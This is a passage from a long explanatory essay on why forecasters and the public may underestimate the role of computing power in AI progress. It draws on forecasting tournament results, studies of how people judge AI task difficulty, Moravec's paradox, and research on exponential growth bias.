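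With Cotra's own figures, her model gives a 46% chance that the compute needed for transformative AI will be available by 2050. When Hadshar used the superforecasters' median forecasts instead, the chance fell to about 20%, mostly because of their forecasts of spending and chip prices. Epoch's model, which estimates the necessary compute from scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain, gives a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median is 2065.

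The superforecasters didn't accept these models. Cotra's model with their inputs gives a chance of about 35% by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, they gave 3.75%. Their doubts therefore went well beyond the supply of compute. Some of the gap arises because the question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. They gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date, so many of them apparently thought it could arrive without such growth. The answers are also rather unreliable, because the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than the chance by 2070, even though growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100.

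### The error extended to algorithms

The forecasters underestimated algorithmic progress as well as compute. The superforecasters' range for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency lies entirely below Epoch's, and the experts' range barely reaches the bottom of Epoch's. (Elsewhere, the same post gives Epoch's range as 2.2- to 5.6-fold, which the experts' range doesn't reach.) The forecasters seem to have expected AI progress in general to slow.

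The comparison is imperfect because participants predicted gains on one old task, recognising the images that AlexNet had recognised, whereas Epoch's figure covers language as well as vision. One team noticed that the public list of results for this task had attracted no new entries, and suggested that researchers might aim for accuracy instead of efficiency. Those are reasons to expect slow progress on the task even if algorithms in general improve quickly. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra. They expected the compute needed for the task to halve every 1.6 years, while she expected the compute needed for transformative AI to halve every two to three and a half years.

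These forecasts also imply how much weight the superforecasters gave to compute relative to algorithms, though nobody asked them directly. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years and the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, which together imply that physical compute would grow by about 29%, or 0.11 orders of magnitude, a year. (Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year.) Algorithmic progress that halves the necessary compute every 1.6 years adds another 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. Compute's share of the total is therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.30, or about 37%.

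The 37% share is reasonable, since the published estimates of algorithmic progress described earlier leave between 35% and 59% of progress to compute. The superforecasters expected compute to grow far too slowly, but they also expected algorithms to improve too slowly, and compute's share still fell within that range. The 37% is approximate because the calculation combines forecasts for different periods and relies on a single narrow task. It also applies to future progress, and the same people might have given compute a different share of past progress.

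### Surprised by test scores

By the middle of 2025, the institute could score the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published a summary of the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes it discusses were about what AI systems could do. MATH is a set of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, MMLU is the broad multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

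| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability isn't necessarily a mistake, because unlikely things happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But a single burst of progress in language models raised all the scores at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. That is still enough to say that the superforecasters expected too little progress and that the experts did better.

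Although experts led on some questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have beaten only about 3% of participants. This is one of the few direct comparisons between skilled forecasters and the public. But the score combines AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and it doesn't show whether the public expected too much of AI or too little.

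Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's explanation is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A method can do well on such questions without being good at predicting fast growth, as the "no change" method did, so these results don't show that the forecasters should simply have extended the curve for compute.

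### Too hopeful about hydrogen

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount.

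A general tendency to underestimate new technologies doesn't easily explain these errors. The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI. Any psychological explanation of their mistakes about compute therefore also has to explain why they erred in the opposite direction on carbon capture. A bias against expecting exponential growth might explain both, since carbon capture didn't grow exponentially, but this would need separate evidence.

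AI forecasts have also erred in both directions. Cotra reviewed the predictions AI researchers made in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, but faster in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to be able to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, and it could by 2021.

### The contest of 2021

The results of an earlier contest had already shown superforecasters that language models could improve faster than forecasters expected. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran the contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind in mid-2021. Two of its six questions were about language models' scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. According to Cotra, whose employer paid for the contest, forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from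 about 7% to about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

The MATH result depended on luck as well as the forecasters' judgement. Google published the highest-scoring model, Minerva, on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if Google had published a week later, the forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic. Google built Minerva by training a very large language model further on mathematical text, then had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. More compute, better data and a new method all contributed to the score.

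Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the superforecasters did. He was surprised that they predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have included 50%. The report that AI experts did worse than superforecasters in 2021 seems to rest largely on him, because Cotra found no similar predictions by other researchers. In 2022 he made new forecasts for the following year, and both results fell well within his range. Because he corrected himself so quickly, his earlier error probably came from a lack of information. Superforecasters as a group, however, made the same kind of mistake again in the tournament a few months after the first contest ended.

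### A low score forecast has many possible causes

A low forecast can come from underrating algorithms as well as compute, so these results don't prove that forecasters underestimate compute. The possible causes are hard to tell apart in the 2021 contest, where forecasters expected a gain of 13 points on MMLU and the true gain was 24. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute supplies 59% of the growth in effective compute. Under those assumptions, someone could arrive at the 13-point forecast by expecting compute to grow only 1.4-fold a year, with everything else correct. The same forecast could come from someone who knew both growth rates exactly but assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about half as many points as it really does.

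Ignoring the growth of compute can't fully explain the superforecasters' low forecast on MATH. The score rose by 43 points, and they expected a rise of 6. A forecaster who assumed no growth in compute but got everything else right would still have expected 41% of the actual gain, or about 17 points. This calculation is only illustrative, because real scores follow an S-curve and sometimes jump, but it suggests that the superforecasters also misjudged something besides compute.

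Forecasters had expert support for giving compute little weight when predicting scores on the MATH test. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms "rather than just scale".

A better test would compare each participant's forecast of compute spending with how much the scores surprised them. Compute would be a likelier cause of the surprise if the participants who predicted the least spending were also the most surprised. If the two were unrelated, the surprise would need another explanation.

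### People who follow AI closely

In late 2024 and early 2025, a very different group made forecasts for the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

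The forecasters' median predictions of test scores were good. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. They guessed too low on tests of cybersecurity (62% predicted, 82% actual) and computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual), and too high on a test of programming (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). So it is possible to predict scores a year ahead without a strong bias toward guessing too high or too low. These forecasters chose to take part because they were interested in AI, and the survey had told them the latest scores.

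The forecasters did much worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. As in the tournament, one cause was an outdated starting point. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

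Revenue pays for a good deal of compute, but the two are not the same. The contrast between the two sets of answers suggests that people can forecast AI's capabilities by extending the trend in past scores, without accurately understanding the industry behind them. The accuracy of someone's test-score forecasts therefore doesn't prove whether they have given compute the right weight.

### The panel that followed the tournament

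The Forecasting Research Institute has since replaced the single tournament with monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys, which track what experts, superforecasters and the general public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. Repeated surveys should show whether a group corrects its mistakes, which a single tournament can't.

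Early signs suggest that experts still guess low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The experts disagreed widely, so some must have come closer than the median.

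This, too, is a forecast of a score, so it isn't evidence about compute in particular. The panel could provide such evidence by asking all three groups to forecast the cost of the largest training run. As in the 100-point survey proposed earlier, a random half of each group would see the recent figures first.

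## Does the apparent difficulty of a problem mislead people?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament could start from figures such as the current cost of a training run. Most people who wonder whether a machine will soon manage some task have no such figures, only a sense of how hard the task is. One proposed explanation for underweighting is that they rely on this sense and then allow too little for computing power.

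Suppose a pollster asks Erik when a computer will be able to write a good detective novel. He can't look up the answer, so he thinks about the task. He couldn't write such a novel himself, and even people who write them struggle to explain how they do it. The task seems far off, so his first guess is fifty years. Then he remembers that computers keep getting faster and takes off five years. If the growth of compute justified taking off thirty, Erik has given it too little weight, even though he tried to allow for it.

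According to this explanation, people base a forecast on how difficult a problem seems, and then adjust the forecast too little. Psychologists have studied both habits, though not in people thinking about computer hardware.

### Anchoring and attribute substitution

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) demonstrates anchoring with an experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

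People also supply their own anchors. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while the group that saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the low estimates to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting upwards far too little.

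Anchoring can make people too hopeful as well as too doubtful. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to a bet with an even chance, although the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. They seem to have started from 90% and adjusted too little. They also underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag that was 10% red, which is 52%. By the same logic, people will be too confident of success if they think a machine needs seven separate advances, each of them likely, and too pessimistic if they see seven possible routes, each of them unlikely.

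Erik's first step, from "this feels hard" to "fifty years", is closer to *attribute substitution*, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a difficult one. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2012, first published in 2002), Kahneman and Frederick use this idea to explain some of the older findings. In one study, participants read short descriptions of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. Some participants knew that the group contained 70 engineers, and others that it contained 30. This should have changed the odds by a factor of more than five, but both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers, apparently because they judged how much each person resembled an engineer.

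Attribute substitution fits the proposed mechanism better than anchoring. An anchor has to be on the same scale as the answer, and a feeling of difficulty isn't a number of years. Once Erik has converted his feeling into fifty years, that figure can act as an anchor, so anchoring may explain why he takes off only five. Anchoring better describes the tournament teams that began with present costs, because they had a dollar figure from the start.

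The experiment with engineers and lawyers also suggests how people could know about a trend and still neglect it. Participants given no description of the person used the 70 and the 30 correctly. Those who read a description that revealed nothing about the person's job ignored both figures and answered 50%. The growth of compute is similar background information, since it applies to every task, and people might neglect it once they picture a particular task that seems hard. This is only an analogy, but it predicts something different from anchoring. If Erik is anchoring, an arbitrary date mentioned beforehand should shift his answer. If he is substituting, he should give later dates to the tasks that feel harder when he dates a long list of them.

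### How people predict what AI can do

Economists have tested whether people judge how hard a problem is for AI by how hard it is for humans, though they asked about existing systems, not future ones. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems that people found easy and about the same share of those they found hard.

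The researchers had each participant try ten problems. Then 911 participants estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. They earned more for accurate predictions. For every ten-point rise in how difficult a problem was for humans, the predicted chance of success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a person.

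On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But their predictions were too high for the easiest problems, at about 90%, and too low for the hardest, at about 65%. How hard a problem was for humans explained only about an eighth of the variation in their predictions, which also depended on other things, such as how good each participant thought ChatGPT was in general. People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as someone who is very good at mathematics. Their predictions for it fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as those of the most optimistic tenth of participants who were predicting a human's performance.

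About 800 participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem and revised an earlier prediction. If it had succeeded, they raised their prediction by about 13 points more when the problem was hard than when it was easy. If it had failed, they lowered their prediction by about 5 points more when the problem was easy than when it was hard. Lowering it more was a mistake, because this version of ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were little help in predicting how it would do on hard ones. The same reasoning is sensible when judging a pupil, because a child who can't add probably can't do algebra either.

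Experience didn't fully correct the habit. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI system, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI system was better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI system. But 34% of participants ended up using the system for everything when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a featureless black box. By the first section's standard, this looks more like a bias than simple ignorance, because participants had the relevant facts throughout. But it made them rely on the AI system too much, so how hard a problem is for humans can also lead people to overestimate a machine.

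*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised their estimate if they wished. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers searched for pairs that did. A statistical model fitted to the participants' responses gives a 46% chance that people will revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

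One example from Vafa and colleagues matches the findings on school mathematics. When a language model correctly answers a basic question about colour, people are unlikely to expect more of it in chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to change their expectations. The researchers warn that this reading of their examples doesn't always hold. They also found that the larger models could inspire too much confidence. For users who need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, people's expectations fit GPT-4 slightly less well than they fit several much smaller models. The difference was tiny and estimated from a statistical model of people's beliefs. Still, if people always expected too little of bigger systems, the error should have gone the other way.

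A newer experiment did not find the effect its designers had predicted, that people would rely less on an AI tool after seeing it fail at easy tasks than after seeing it fail at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen mistakes on easy diagrams bid only slightly less than people who had seen them on hard ones (23 cents against 25), a difference that could have been due to chance.

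This result conflicts less with the work on school mathematics than it may seem to. The bids measured how willing people were to use the tool, not how they expected its success to vary with difficulty. The researchers had also designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Mistakes on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than mistakes on hard ones did. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a machine with unusual strengths and weaknesses if they can easily see what these are, just as people don't distrust a calculator because it can't hold a conversation.

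Other experiments suggest that people extend beliefs formed elsewhere to AI and are slow to revise them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants carried their opinion of an AI system's accuracy from one task to an unrelated one, then revised it less than the evidence justified. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen otherwise. In a laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people tried to predict the choices of the language model GPT-4o, and their average predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to the model's.

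### The untested link to computing power

These studies are fairly good evidence that people judge AI partly by human standards of difficulty, but no experiment has yet shown that a task's apparent difficulty lowers the weight people put on compute. The participants were using existing systems or predicting their behavior, not forecasting what larger systems would do, and the researchers didn't measure how much influence people attributed to hardware. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* is more directly relevant, but it is purely theoretical and doesn't establish that difficulty makes people underestimate the benefits of scale.

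The apparent difficulty of a task could instead lead people to give hardware more credit when a machine succeeds. If they think the task is extremely hard, they may conclude that only an enormous computer could do it. Many people reacted to Deep Blue this way.

An experiment could test whether people give compute less weight when a task seems hard. Researchers could ask people how likely an AI system's successor is to manage various tasks in five years, after telling a random half of them that the successor will have a thousand times the training compute. If people do give compute less weight for hard-seeming tasks, this information should raise their forecasts less for those tasks. The researchers would need to choose tasks on which larger models have improved by similar amounts, since otherwise a smaller increase for the hard-seeming tasks might be correct. They would also have to avoid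 very easy tasks, because someone who already expects a 95% chance of success can't raise the figure by much.

### Moravec's paradox

Researchers have long known that people and machines often find different things difficult, so judging a problem by how hard it is for people can be misleading. Dreyfuss and Raux open their paper by quoting the psychologist Steven Pinker's line that in AI "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This pattern is called *Moravec's paradox*, after the same Hans Moravec who argued for more computing power in 1976. Computers could do algebra and play respectable chess decades before they could recognise a cup on a cluttered table.

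The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, and we do both without effort or awareness. Formal reasoning is recent, so we do it slowly and with noticeable effort. How hard a task feels is therefore weak evidence of how much calculation it requires. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes most people several minutes, but it requires only 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. We recognise a friend in a fraction of a second without trying, yet by Moravec's estimate, described earlier, the visual system performs the equivalent of ten billion small calculations every second.

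Apparent difficulty can mislead people about compute, because the tasks that feel easiest can need the most computing power. Someone who judged difficulty by the effort a task takes a person would have expected machines to see long before they could play chess. When that didn't happen, they might have blamed only the programs, even though the computers were also far too slow.

What is difficult for people still differs from what is difficult for machines, although the pattern has changed as machines have learned to recognise images and speech. In a set of word puzzles described in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of human players found the words "loll" and "illicit", but language models missed them about 98% of the time. These models process text in chunks that often span several letters, which may be why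 they have trouble with spelling. Models can also succeed where people fail. In a test on Dutch word puzzles reported in *The Shared Word* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single cause for the difference.

### Does a designer have to understand intelligence?

Some people discount hardware for a more principled reason. They argue that nobody understands intelligence, and that a faster computer is no use if nobody knows how to write the program. To conclude that more hardware can't produce intelligence, they must also assume, though they rarely say so, that a machine can acquire a skill only if its designer understands how the skill works.

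That premise is roughly true of programs people write by hand. Someone programming a computer to calculate income tax has to know the tax rules, and a faster computer won't supply them. In the poll described earlier, a third of Americans thought chatbots had learned to write because programmers wrote down rules. The premise will seem like common sense to anyone who believes this.

Developers don't need to understand how a task is done to build a system that learns to do it. A language model learns to predict text from examples, and nobody has to explain grammar to it. AlphaGo's designers never supplied the understanding of human play that McCarthy had thought Go programs needed. Farmers similarly bred faster horses and sweeter apples for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed.

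Developers do need to understand enough to choose a design that can learn the skill, provide suitable examples or practice, and measure success. A better version of the argument is therefore that we understand intelligence too poorly to know what to train a machine to do. A program can easily check whether a network predicted the right word or won a game of Go, but not whether someone has given wise advice about a marriage, and more chips don't solve that problem. This version applies to particular skills, and it is stronger for those that developers can't measure well, either directly or through a close substitute.

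Rejecting the missing premise removes an objection to relying on more hardware, but it doesn't prove that more hardware will be enough. An LSTM trained with more compute improves less than a Transformer does, and some future ability may require a design that nobody has invented. Yudkowsky argued that our ignorance about intelligence also makes forecasting harder, because we can't tell how much compute is enough. This is a good reason to be uncertain about dates, but not to be confident that the date will never come.

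### When difficulty is a useful signal

People who use a task's difficulty for humans to judge its difficulty for a machine are often right. *HUME* (2025) compares people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, such as judging how similar two sentences are. The rank correlation between human and model performance was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 would mean no relation between the two orders. *The Shared Word* also found some overlap. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. Someone with no other information could reasonably use human difficulty as a first estimate of model difficulty on tasks like these.

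The overlap between what people and AI systems find hard depends on the task, however. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many attempts to mark schoolchildren's short answers with AI, used agreement between human markers to measure how hard each question was to mark. This agreement didn't reliably predict how closely AI marks would match human marks. Larger models did somewhat better, but size mattered less than whether marking a question depended on understanding the meaning of the answer.

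There are also tasks that added scale hasn't solved. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether language models could judge how difficult exam questions are for students, which would save schools the cost of trying the questions out. Larger models weren't reliably better. The models tended to agree with one another but not with the students' actual results. The researchers think this is because a model that knows the answer can't set that knowledge aside and imitate a student who doesn't. They gave the models instructions but no worked examples, so a different method might do better. Still, a prediction that more compute alone would solve this problem would have been wrong so far.

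It is less clear that a problem's apparent difficulty would have warned anyone. Many people would probably guess that a machine able to solve an exam question could also tell how hard it was, but more computing power did not bring that ability. It did bring success in competition mathematics, which looked very hard. Comparing small and large models on the task itself is a better guide, but it can also mislead. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" drew the wrong conclusion from such a comparison a year before Minerva's success.

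## Does trouble with exponential growth lead people to discount hardware?

People who look up the growth of compute, instead of going by how hard a task feels, can still underestimate it. Suppose Fiona reads that the compute used to train the largest AI models grows fivefold a year, and she wants to estimate the amount used in four years. In the first year it rises from 1 unit to 5, an increase of 4. She adds another 4 for each of the next three years and gets 17 units. The correct answer is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625 units.

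Fiona has the right growth rate but turns it into a fixed yearly amount. This error is called exponential growth bias, and researchers have studied it for fifty years using problems about pollution, loans, savings and infections. Their experiments leave little doubt that it is common and often large. But it distorts people's beliefs about AI less than the gap between 17 and 625 suggests.

### Pollution, loans and savings

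Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, credit the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria with the first published experiment on the bias, in 1975. Participants saw a pollution index that had grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year since 1970 and had to estimate its value in 1979. Continuing the series gives about 22,000, but 90 percent of participants answered with less than half of that.

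According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, such answers fit a formula in which people multiply at every step, but by too small a number, rather than adding a fixed amount as Fiona does. If a series grows by a factor of *g* per step, people continue it as though it grew by about *g*ᵝ, with β typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, people would continue a series that grows 2.7-fold a year as though it grew 22% a year. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their answers, so a longer record of training compute might not either.

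Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*, although researchers cite it more and more. Low answers to questions of this kind can also be reasonable forecasts, because someone who sees pollution soaring may expect governments to act. Questions about money can avoid this problem by stating the interest rate for the whole period, but people still underestimate the growth. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 5% interest, $1,000 becomes about $7,000 in that time, while a straight line gives $3,000.

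Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in two American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers had asked people to imagine buying something for $1,000 and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments. People said how much they would expect to repay in total, and then what interest rate this implied. If someone said $1,200, the true yearly rate was about 35% rather than the obvious 20%, because the borrower would owe the full $1,000 only for the first month. Nearly everyone (98%) gave too low a rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households. However, this is a rough measure of the bias, because the error in this example comes mostly from forgetting that the debt shrinks every month, and only partly from neglecting compound interest.

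For a cleaner test, Levy and Tasoff invited 990 members of a representative American panel, and 569 took part online. In one question, a $100 asset grows by 10% each period, and participants had to say how much a second asset, which doesn't grow, must be worth to equal it after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, and a person who ignores compounding says $300. Each answer within 10% of the correct one earned 80 cents, and less accurate answers earned less. Participants had a week to answer and could use calculators and spreadsheets or ask friends for help.

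Levy and Tasoff estimated a number, α, from each person's answers to ten such questions. Someone with an α of 1 compounds correctly, and someone with an α of 0 adds the same interest every period, as Fiona does. Someone in between acts as though only part of the interest earns further interest. The median α was 0.6, about a third of participants were at 0, and 96% were below 1. Three-quarters of them correctly worked out growth over a single period, so most people can apply a growth rate once but go wrong when they have to apply it repeatedly.

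Some participants had more basic trouble with arithmetic. When a question involved regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the total deposited, before interest.

### Do education and money help?

A general education doesn't seem to protect people, since Levy and Tasoff found no link between α and either education or age. Knowing mathematics may help more than years of schooling. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people continue curves on charts, and those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less. But in *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, students of the humanities and of the formal sciences did about equally well at first, and the science students pulled ahead only after a short lesson. So journalists and civil servants who follow AI for work can't count on their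 degrees to keep them from making Fiona's mistake.

Paying for accuracy doesn't eliminate the bias either, since it appeared in Levy and Tasoff's experiment even though everyone earned money for good answers. The experiment had no unpaid group for comparison, so payment may still have reduced the bias. The sums were also small.

People rarely notice the error. In a paid experiment reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. They point out that a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works. It would only confirm Fiona's sum, which is correct.

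Knowing about the bias isn't enough to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that, among people who had estimated numbers of infections, more than 80% correctly expected others to guess too low, but they also guessed too low themselves.

### From a growth rate to a better model

An error about compute matters for a forecast of AI only through its effect on what the systems can do. If a model's error falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05, as in the scaling-law example earlier, we can work out how much improvement each kind of mistake would lead someone to expect after four years of fivefold growth:

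| How the person handles the growth | Expected growth in compute | Expected cut in the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds correctly | 625-fold | 28% |
| Has the median bias in Levy and Tasoff's sample (α = 0.6) | 140-fold | 22% |
| Adds the first year's increase every year (α = 0) | 17-fold | 13% |
| Follows the 1975 formula, with β at 0.2 | 3.6-fold | 6% |

Fiona underestimates compute by a factor of 37, but she still expects about half the true improvement. Compute has diminishing returns, so most of the compute she overlooks would have brought little improvement per unit. Someone with the median bias would expect about four-fifths of the true improvement, and few people would notice an error of that size in a forecast of AI.

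These figures come from applying formulas from experiments with modest interest rates to growth of 400% a year, so the middle rows are only rough guides. Fiona's result depends little on the scaling exponent. With the steeper 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the correct cut in error is 45% and she would expect 23%, still about half. The length of the forecast matters more. After ten years compute would be nearly ten million times as large, and Fiona would expect 41 times. At the original exponent, the error should then fall by 55%, and she would expect 17%. The bias therefore explains low forecasts of the distant future better than it explains surprise at next year's models.

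A small drop in error can sometimes raise test scores sharply, so Fiona might also expect a model to fall just short of passing.

### Why the credit may come out right anyway

The bias bears most directly on the growth error. It explains much less well why people would give compute too little credit compared with algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency also grows exponentially. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. After four years, they have grown 625-fold and 81-fold, which gives compute the 59% share calculated earlier. Fiona would badly underestimate both, at 17-fold and 9-fold, but compute's share would fall only to 56%.

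A non-specialist would badly misjudge hardware's share of AI progress only if she thought about hardware and algorithms differently, perhaps seeing hardware as a quantity and algorithms as a series of brilliant inventions. Exponential growth bias can't explain that difference.

The bias can affect beliefs about the past as well as forecasts. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Someone looking back at AI might similarly think the systems of 2012 ran on much bigger computers than they did, and conclude that hardware hasn't changed enough to matter.

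Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, at a time when President Trump was playing down the virus. So how badly people misjudge exponential growth depends on what they have heard about the subject, or want to believe about it, as well as on their arithmetic.

Straight-line thinking can make hardware look better than it is when the quantity is falling. If the price of a calculation falls by 20% a year, about a third of the original price remains after five years. A person who subtracts the same amount every year expects the price to reach zero by then. Levy and Tasoff found that people underestimate assets that lose value at a constant rate. Fiona would therefore underestimate the growth of compute but overestimate the fall in its price, so whether she underrates or overrates hardware progress depends on which of the two a newspaper reports.

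### What has this to do with AI?

Some recent papers on AI assume this connection. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called our inability to understand the exponential function humanity's greatest shortcoming, and suggests that AI may be another example. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, also cite Bartlett and add that humans have a bias toward linear extrapolation. Both papers support the claim with the opinions of well-known thinkers rather than a test of how people judge AI. The experiments with money and infections make the claim plausible, but it is still a guess.

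People who know about the bias can also make the opposite mistake. *The economic alignment problem* calculates that AI systems will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years, because the difficulty of the tasks they can complete doubles every seven months. Difficulty here is measured by how long the tasks take people. A system that goes from one-hour jobs to thousand-hour jobs has improved enormously, but it isn't clear what "1,000 times as capable" would mean. The paper does warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Similarly, a reader who learns that compute will grow 625-fold may expect AI to get 625 times better, when a scaling law predicts that its error will fall by about a quarter.

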